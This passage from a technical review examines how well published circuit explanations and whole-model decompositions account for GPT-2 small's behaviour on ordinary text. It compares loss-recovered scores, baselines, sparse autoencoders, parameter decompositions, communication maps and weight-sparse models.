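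In Somani's experiments on a tiny model of about 8,000 parameters, retraining after the replacement restored performance, but the model had learned to bypass the program. The same could happen if researchers retrained GPT-2 small after rebuilding the union. The parts they hadn't replaced could learn to compensate for the damage, and the score would no longer measure how well the descriptions work. Somani avoided this in the larger model by freezing everything except the weights that read from and write to the programmed head.

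### How well does the textbook account of induction explain general text?

Induction is the best test case because the usual account of it is precise and applies to any text with repetition. In this account, the output of a previous-token head determines which earlier positions an induction head attends to.

Two studies tested this account with the methods above. Both used a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. It was apparently the same model, since the important heads have the same numbers in both studies. Head 0.0 is the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are the induction heads. These are unrelated to the heads with those numbers in GPT-2 small.

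Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran the test on 100,000 passages of OpenWebText, scoring every token. They first gave the two induction heads input from a random other passage, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, counting rises and falls alike. This was the baseline. They then gave the heads the correct input only along the paths that the account says matter. The textbook account explained 28.2% of the change, so they added more paths:

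| What the induction heads use | Change in loss explained |
|---|---|
| The current token, the token to copy and the previous-token head | 28.2% |
| Also what the other first-layer heads write at the relevant positions | 48.6% |
| Also matches of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let head 1.5 copy without a match | 73.5% |

The last row covers a separate behavior, which the paper calls parroting. Once certain words have appeared, especially names, head 1.5 seems to make the model more likely to predict them again, whatever came before them the first time. The researchers noticed this by looking at tokens where the explanation failed. In an article about the Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival, the full model predicted "Folk" after the second "Newport". The patched model did better on the actual next word, "Jazz", because it was worse at induction. Ordinary loss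 recovered would have counted that as a success, but the absolute difference counts it as an error.

The other study, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, focused on contexts where induction was likely to help. It selected tokens after which a simple induction rule improved on bigram predictions on average, then tested the model on whatever followed those tokens. Scrambling the input to the induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the textbook account recovered 35% of that difference.

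The account's parts recovered much more of the loss when tested separately than together. An induction head has three inputs: a query from the current position, keys that determine which earlier positions match, and values that it can copy. Restricting only the values to what the account allows recovered 90% of the loss, so testing the values alone would have made the account look nearly complete. Restricting only the keys recovered 79%, and restricting only the queries recovered 51%.

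Adding the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads raised the combined score to 62%, and allowing the queries and keys to depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Letting four first-layer heads run normally gave 91% but left their exact behaviour unspecified. The preferred account was more specific, with three of the four always attending to the current token, and scored 86%. Adding a short list of cases in which the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after a quotation mark or the word "a", raised this to 89%.

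Scores are lower across all tokens than on the selected ones, but the study doesn't report by how much. A breakdown by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gives some indication, though it uses a different baseline from their main results. Their account with three-token matches explained 76% of the change in loss where induction helps and 44% across all tokens.

These percentages are shares of the effect of two heads, with everything else in the model running normally, so they don't mean that induction explains three-quarters of the model's loss. They are discouraging for GPT-2 small, because the standard description of the best-understood kind of head left out around two-thirds of what two heads did in a very small model. Researchers worked out the descriptions of most heads in the union on a single sentence template, and these descriptions would probably miss more of what the heads do on general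 text. The heads' effects would also pass through ten more layers and the MLPs.

### What general text needs that task prompts hide

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small, but only on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which the model usually continues with a larger number. With every MLP left running, heads 9.1 and 8.8 alone recovered 72.8% of the effect of changing the number, and eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%. Heads 9.1 and 8.8 also appear in the published circuits for greater-than and sequences.

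The same experiment shows that a circuit like this can leave out heads that help with the task. The model has to recognise that a number should come next before it can choose one, and the researchers think heads 5.6 and 6.1 help with this. Adding random noise to the input lowered the probability of a numerical answer from 88.1% to 82.5% through head 5.6 and to 83.9% through head 6.1. Swapping in a different number made almost no difference, because the heads still received a number. A search that only swaps numbers would therefore miss them. Head 6.1 is in the union because the sequence circuits include it, but 5.6 isn't in any of the seven published lists.

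A large part of predicting ordinary text is working out what kind of word comes next. The IOI circuit doesn't cover this part either, so a union of such circuits could be good at choosing between similar answers and still have a high loss.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) tests a method that traces a prediction back through GPT-2 small to the input tokens. The test used 300 sentences from the Pile, a large collection of general text. It erased the input tokens one by one, starting either with those the method ranked as most important or with those it ranked as least important. Erasing the most important tokens first lowered the probability of the model's prediction faster in every sentence. With a random ranking, this happened in 49% of sentences, about what chance predicts. The test shows that the method finds the words that mattered, but it doesn't supply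 the missing measurement of how much of the loss any circuit explains.

Chen and colleagues also compared IOI prompts with similar ones in which no name repeats. Most of the circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 contributed much less often when no name repeated. The components in layer 0 contributed almost equally to both sets of prompts, so they seem useful regardless of the task. A component's contribution doesn't prove that the model needs it, but this result fits the evidence that patching misses general-purpose components, which the model would use constantly on ordinary text.

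### Is a high score cheap?

A model can achieve a fairly low loss without doing anything very sophisticated. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen looked at how much of language models' behaviour simple statistics could predict. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 saved versions of models from different points in training, including models of GPT-2 small's size trained on OpenWebText. For tens of thousands of words in web sentences, they predicted the log-probability that each model gave the word from three things:

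- how common the word is
- how often it follows the previous four words, known as its 5-gram probability
- how similar its meaning is to the words before it

These three numbers, which involve no grammar or reasoning, accounted for up to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities. The fit peaked early in training, when models rely heavily on word frequency, at 86% to 98% depending on the model. It then fell, but after the first few steps of training it never dropped below 50% for any model. The figure for a fully trained model is therefore well short of 98%, though still high for such simple measures.

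Variance explained is also different from loss recovered. A regression can stretch and shift its inputs to fit a model's outputs, so a good fit doesn't mean that the statistics themselves predict text well. It also doesn't show that the model computes them. But a good fit does suggest that an explanation could match much of a model's behaviour on ordinary text while missing most of what distinguishes the model from a table of word counts.

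In the essay *Dmitry's Koan*, Dmitry Vaintrob writes that counts of sequences three or four tokens long explain almost all the loss of a large modern language model, measured against an untrained network, yet nobody would say that they explain the model. An n-gram model built from these counts would still have a higher loss than GPT-1 or an even smaller transformer. The last few percentage points of loss recovered can therefore reflect most of the abilities people care about.

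In the IOI task, for example, a 5-gram model predicting the word after "John gave a drink to" uses only "gave a drink to". That context excludes both names from the start of the sentence, so the model can only rank "Mary" and "John" by their general frequency, while GPT-2 small almost always gives the correct name a higher probability. An explanation could therefore recover a large share of the loss on web text and miss the whole IOI mechanism. Preserving performance on a demanding task is a harder test, especially if a weaker model does badly on the task. If the weaker model gets half as many answers right as the stronger one, and an explanation preserves 80% of the stronger model's score, the explanation must include something that the weaker model lacks.

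A circuit's contribution to lowering the average loss is the share of tokens where it helps multiplied by how much it lowers the loss on those tokens. The task studies don't report how common their contexts are in web text, so nobody can yet calculate this for the IOI or greater-than circuit. If those contexts are rare, even a perfect account of both circuits would explain very little of the loss.

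### The case for keeping the measure

Vaintrob argues that every interpretation holds only at some level of precision, and that researchers should state that level. Explaining a model exactly would mean explaining noise and every memorised quotation, including those that help the model predict new text because people keep reposting them. He still considers loss on unseen text a reasonable stand-in for the level of precision, as long as researchers also judge the explanation's quality in other respects.

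He also suggests making the number more meaningful by comparing the explanation with a weaker version of the same model. If the explained GPT-2 small had a loss of 4.5, researchers would find the point in training when the model itself had that loss and check which mechanisms it had by then. If the IOI circuit didn't exist yet, that level of loss would be too coarse to be informative about IOI. This is feasible with the retrained GPT-2 models that Michaelov and colleagues used, which have saved versions from throughout training, although their circuits might differ from those in OpenAI's model.

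Loss on ordinary text can expose gaps that task scores miss, because the text contains whatever people happened to write. For a task score, a researcher chooses the task, the prompts and the pair of answers to compare, and each choice can leave out something that the circuit doesn't explain. In the induction studies, the textbook account looked convincing in attention patterns, and its faults became clear only when researchers measured how much of the loss it recovered.

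A harder baseline would answer much of the objection that high scores are easy to get. Suppose an n-gram model had a loss of 4.7 on the same text (another invented figure). The explanation with a loss of 4.5, which recovered 82% against uniform guessing, would then recover (4.7 − 4.5) / (4.7 − 3.13), or 13%. Reporting the losses as well as the percentage would let readers use any baseline they prefer.

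## Can methods that decompose the whole model fill the gap?

Methods that start from whole layers or whole models can fill some of the gap. They don't depend on anyone choosing a task, so they can find components that aren't in any published circuit. Several also recover known head roles in GPT-2 small. But no method below both covers all of GPT-2 small's layers and has a reported measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text when the decomposition replaces the original.

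### Features of the attention layers

The estimate that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic came from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each layer's attention output from a small number of features. In GPT-2 small, fewer than 20 features per layer are active at a typical token.

Many of these features match published head roles, although the training involves no specific task. Layer 3 has features for repeated tokens, largely from head 3.0, and layer 5 has induction features from head 5.5. In layer 9, some features promote the next item in a series and depend mostly on head 9.1, while others promote a particular name and depend mostly on heads 9.6 and 9.9. The researchers knew these roles in advance, which made matching features easier to spot. They also found behaviour that no circuit in the inventory covers, such as a layer 9 feature that completes "two and a" with "half".

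To measure loss, researchers replace a layer's real attention output with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoders often recover more than 80% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but zero ablation is a weak baseline. Wang notes in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that zeroing a layer's output also removes the constant offset that later components rely on, which makes the layer look more important than it is.

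The choice of baseline could change the score a lot. In an invented example, the full model has a loss of 3.13, which rises to 3.63 when one layer's attention output is replaced with zeros and to 3.23 when it is replaced with its average. If the autoencoder's reconstruction gives a loss of 3.21, it recovers (3.63 − 3.21) / (3.63 − 3.13), or 84%, against the zero baseline, but (3.23 − 3.21) / (3.23 − 3.13), or 20%, against the average.

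Each score also applies to a single layer, with the rest of the model running normally. If all 12 attention layers were replaced at once, the errors would build up, and the MLP layers, which hold twice as many weights as the heads, would still be unexplained.

### Splitting all 72 weight matrices

Autoencoder features describe what a layer writes but don't identify the weights that produce it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) introduces activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which splits up the weights themselves. Outside its embeddings, GPT-2 small has 72 large weight matrices, six per layer. In each layer, four hold the query, key, value and output weights for all 12 heads, and two belong to the MLP.

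ASPD approximates the output of each matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

output ≈ Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Here x is the matrix's input. Piece c measures how much of the direction v_c the input contains, then writes that amount along the direction u_c. The gate g_c is 1 if the piece is active at the current token and 0 if it isn't.

Many different sets of pieces could reproduce the same matrix. To choose among them, Cao and colleagues also train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and pair each piece with one of the autoencoder's features, so that the piece is active only when the feature is. Training jointly reduces the errors in the matrix's output and the reconstructed residual stream. This ties each piece to something the model represents on real text, here 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

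The decomposition has 6,144 pieces per matrix, or 442,368 in total. About 32 per matrix are active at each token, or 2,304 across the model, which is 0.5% of the total. The full set covers every head and MLP layer, which together hold 68% of the model's weights. The embeddings hold nearly all the rest. But each piece consists of two vectors, so the full set contains about 1.02 billion numbers, 12 times as many as the weights it describes. The decomposition simplifies the model only if people can understand the few pieces active at each token.

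### How much of the IOI circuit does it recover?

Cao and colleagues tested this on the standard IOI prompt about Mary and John. They looked at one head from each main class of the published circuit and described the most important pieces by what activates them.

| Head | Class in IOI | What the pieces respond to | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | "John" at both mentions | this name or token has appeared before |
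| 4.11 | previous-token | a name one token back | this token follows a name |
| 5.5 | induction | a name, matched with a token that follows a name | this is a repeat |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | names, more strongly when repeated | suppress certain names; a name comes next |
| 9.6 | name mover | the output of 8.6, and words for women | a woman's name is more likely, a man's less |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | the output of 8.6, and names | roughly the opposite of 9.6 |

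The links between heads match the published account. The piece of head 3.0 that marks duplicates and the piece of head 5.5 that marks repeats are among the strongest inputs to the pieces of head 8.6 that read the second "John". Three of 8.6's output pieces then feed the queries of heads 9.6 and 11.10 and so help determine which name those heads attend to.

Deleting pieces gives some causal evidence. Removing one pair of query and key pieces from head 5.5 stopped the second "John" from attending to "went". Removing a pair from head 8.6 greatly weakened its attention from "to" to the second "John". The evidence for links between heads is weaker, because it comes from calculating how well one piece's output lines up with the direction that the next piece reads. That calculation ignores the layer norm in between.

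Cao and colleagues used the published circuit to decide which heads and token positions to examine. Their result therefore shows that ASPD can add detail to a known circuit, but not that someone could have discovered the circuit from the 442,368 pieces alone.

Several parts remain unexplained. The pieces in head 5.5 mark a token as following any name, but the mechanism needs it marked as following "John" in particular. The decomposition contains many similar pieces for tokens after names, only a few of which matter, and the researchers don't know whether these do different jobs or the method split one job among several pieces. They also don't know why the output piece of head 8.6 that promotes female pronouns doesn't affect the name movers. They didn't test prompts with three different names.

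The largest gap is in head 9.6, where none of the examined pieces is specific to "Mary". They raise the scores of women's names and lower those of men's names, which is enough to choose between Mary and John but not between Mary and Anna. Yet GPT-2 small ranks the right name first in almost every IOI sentence, including those with two names of the same gender. The pieces that identify individual names may be among those that nobody has examined, or the decomposition may have missed them.

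A separate test, on only the first MLP matrix in layer 0, measured how precisely researchers can use the pieces to edit the model. Removing the pieces most closely tied to a chosen feature concentrated the effect on that feature about three times as well as removing random pieces, but only about 4% of the total change fell on it. Cao and colleagues do not report the model's loss on ordinary text with all 72 matrices replaced. Training fits each matrix separately, so small errors could build up through the 12 layers.

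### A decomposition with a measured loss

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) does report this loss for Goodfire's method, but on a different model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters and was trained on part of the Pile. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces of the same form as those in ASPD. Only about 10,000 of the 38,912 are ever used, and the model needs an average of 205 at each token.

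Unlike ASPD's pieces, VPD's must meet two requirements. First, together with a small remainder, they must add up to the original weights. Second, removing any combination of the pieces that the model doesn't need for a given token should leave the final output unchanged. A second network estimates which pieces are needed for each token. During training, VPD searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

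The next table gives the loss when the pieces, without the remainder, replace the original matrices. The last column shows the point in the model's original training when it had reached the same loss.

| What the model uses | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every piece | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
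| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

This is close to Vaintrob's suggested comparison with a weaker version of the same model. It makes the decomposition look much worse than ordinary loss recovered does. A loss of 2.94 recovers 97% of the gap between uniform guessing and the original model, but the original model reached that loss after only 12% of its training. The decomposition is therefore missing at least part of what the model learned in the other 88%.

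Braun and colleagues compare this with an autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and left the model performing as it would after 10% of its training. VPD does about as well while replacing every layer at once, but the comparison is rough because the two models are so different.

The pieces don't fully pass the method's own test. When the researchers searched for damaging combinations of the pieces labelled as unneeded, the output stayed fairly close to the original after 20 steps, with a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2, so at least some of these pieces can do great damage in the right combination. Braun and colleagues argue, however, that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable.

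VPD's results also raise a problem for circuits described as lists of heads. Most pieces it finds in the attention layers have weights in several heads, and the researchers found that the model's previous-token behaviour in one layer is spread across heads too. If GPT-2 small works this way, a head named in a circuit may hold only part of a mechanism, and the rest may be in heads the circuit leaves out. The evidence comes from a model with six heads per layer, so it may not carry over to GPT-2 small.

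Cao and colleagues tried VPD on the first MLP matrix of GPT-2 small. They gave an AI judge four examples that activated a piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. The judge succeeded 68% of the time for ASPD and 37% for VPD, where guessing would give 20%. VPD's score rose to 53% when the test left out weakly active examples, as VPD's developers recommend. ASPD still did better, but this test measures how easily an observer can recognise what activates a piece. A recognisable piece may still be a poor account of how the model works.

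### A map of every possible connection between heads

Wang's communication map uses the original heads and needs no training. It scores how well the output of one component matches what a later component reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The first component writes to the residual stream through the matrix W, and the second reads from it through the matrix R. The vertical bars denote the overall size of a matrix. The score is high when the first component writes mainly in the directions that the second reads most strongly. For two randomly oriented components in GPT-2 small, C² averages 1/768.

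GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. The earlier head can affect the later head's queries, keys or values, which makes 28,512 candidate links. Most of these links differ from chance in a trained model, so Wang compares each link with others of the same type that span the same number of layers. By this comparison, 1,051 links, or 3.7%, are unusually strong.

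A standard clustering method divides the connected heads into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with 11 heads left over. The community of 30 contains all five of the model's strongest induction heads and two of the three IOI name movers, 9.6 and 9.9. The third, 10.0, was outside this community in all ten clustering runs.

The result for induction is much stronger than the one for IOI. If heads were placed at random in communities of these sizes, all five induction heads would end up together only about once in 440 tries, but two or more of the three name movers would join them about once in ten. In the map, head 4.11 also has the strongest link to the keys of every induction head, as expected from the published account of induction.

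To test the community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The drop in loss from the first 128 tokens to the copy measures how well the model copies. The table shows how much of this drop disappeared when Wang set different heads to their average output.

| Heads removed | Number | Copying lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.09 |
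| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| The other members | 24 | 13.5% | 0.21 |
| Head 4.11 and the other members | 25 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

Removing random sets of 30 heads from the same layers caused a median drop of only 1.9%. Removing either head 4.11 or the other 24 members has a small effect, but removing them all together has a large one, so each can apparently compensate for the loss of the other. A search that removes one head at a time would miss most of this combined effect. The published circuits together include all five induction heads, but they may lack many of the heads that support them.

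The contribution of MLP neurons is more spread out. Removing the 100 neurons with the strongest links to the induction heads had almost no effect on copying, but removing the top 1,000, about 2.7% of the model's neurons, reduced it by 19.5%. Removing matched random sets of 1,000 reduced it by 0.1%. There is little other evidence on how MLPs support induction, which researchers usually describe in terms of heads alone.

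The map has two main limits as an account of the whole model. It shows which components could communicate but not which ones do on a given text, and nobody has tested what the other four communities do. It also has no equivalent of loss recovered, because it contains no replacement for the model that could make predictions. The rises in loss in the table measure how much worse the model predicts without certain heads, not how much the map explains.

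### The smallest set that makes one prediction

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) starts from individual predictions on ordinary text. The search covers 36,864 single neurons and 9,216 single channels within attention heads, a total of 46,080 units that are each much smaller than a whole head or MLP layer. Most of the experiments use a model that Oskin trained on OpenWebText with GPT-2 small's architecture, not OpenAI's released GPT-2 small.

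The search looks for a small set of units that still produces the model's top prediction when every other unit at that position is zero:

1. Start with the units that contribute most to the prediction, taking just enough that removing them would change it.
2. If keeping only these units doesn't produce the right token, find the ones that lack their usual input and add the units that supply it. Repeat until the token comes out on top.
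3. Remove every unit that the set can do without.

The median set had eight units, or 0.017% of the total. Eight random units produced the right token in none of the 115 predictions tested, and the eight units with the largest contributions did so 7% of the time. Oskin also ran the search on 12 models that other people had trained, including the released GPT-2, and the sets ranged from two to 16 units.

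These sets are far smaller than the circuits in the inventory, but each has to work at only one token position, while the rest of the text goes through the complete model. An attention channel in the set can therefore pick up information that thousands of other units computed at earlier positions, as the S-inhibition heads do in IOI.

The test is also easier to pass than a test of loss, because a set succeeds if the right token ranks first, whatever its probability. If the full model gives a token a probability of 33%, a set that gives it 90% and a set that gives it 10% could both pass, although their losses would be very different. Oskin tested only predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%, and left out the 12% of these that the model made even with no units at that position.

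The sets aren't unique, either. When Oskin started the search from random units, it succeeded almost as often, but the sets it found had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.31 with the originals. In a fifth of cases, the two sets shared no units. This fits the evidence from edge-based searches that one computation can yield many circuits. Combining the smallest sets for a large sample of text would therefore produce a long list of units, many of which could replace one another.

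In measurements of the remaining units, Oskin found that one fixed linear map of a layer's input predicts about three quarters of what the layer adds to the residual stream, whatever token comes next. Oskin interprets this predictable part as carrying information from layer to layer and keeping it organised. If that is right, much of what GPT-2 small's components do may be routine work that no task circuit would describe, because it is the same for every task.

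### Training a model to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided much of this difficulty by changing the model. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is not zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

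They then searched for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the right quote mark. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value over the general training data, not over the task's own prompts. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same training loss.

The quote circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer detect that a quote mark is present and whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit fully explains the task, but its parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model and it uses only nine, so it explains only some of what they are connected to.

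A good explanation of a circuit can predict a model's mistakes. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tested this and found that the model did make the mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability also made it, which suggests that they use a related method.

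The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also studied their models one task at a time, so the share of each model that the 20 circuits cover together is still unknown.

None of these circuits belongs to GPT-2 small. To connect sparse models to existing ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. They changed one channel in the sparse model and passed the change through the bridges to the ordinary model. Altering the channel for quote type made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker on a second task, predicting the colon after "while True".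 The same approach could in principle produce a sparse counterpart of GPT-2 small, but the counterpart would have to match it on far more than two behaviours before its circuits could explain the original.
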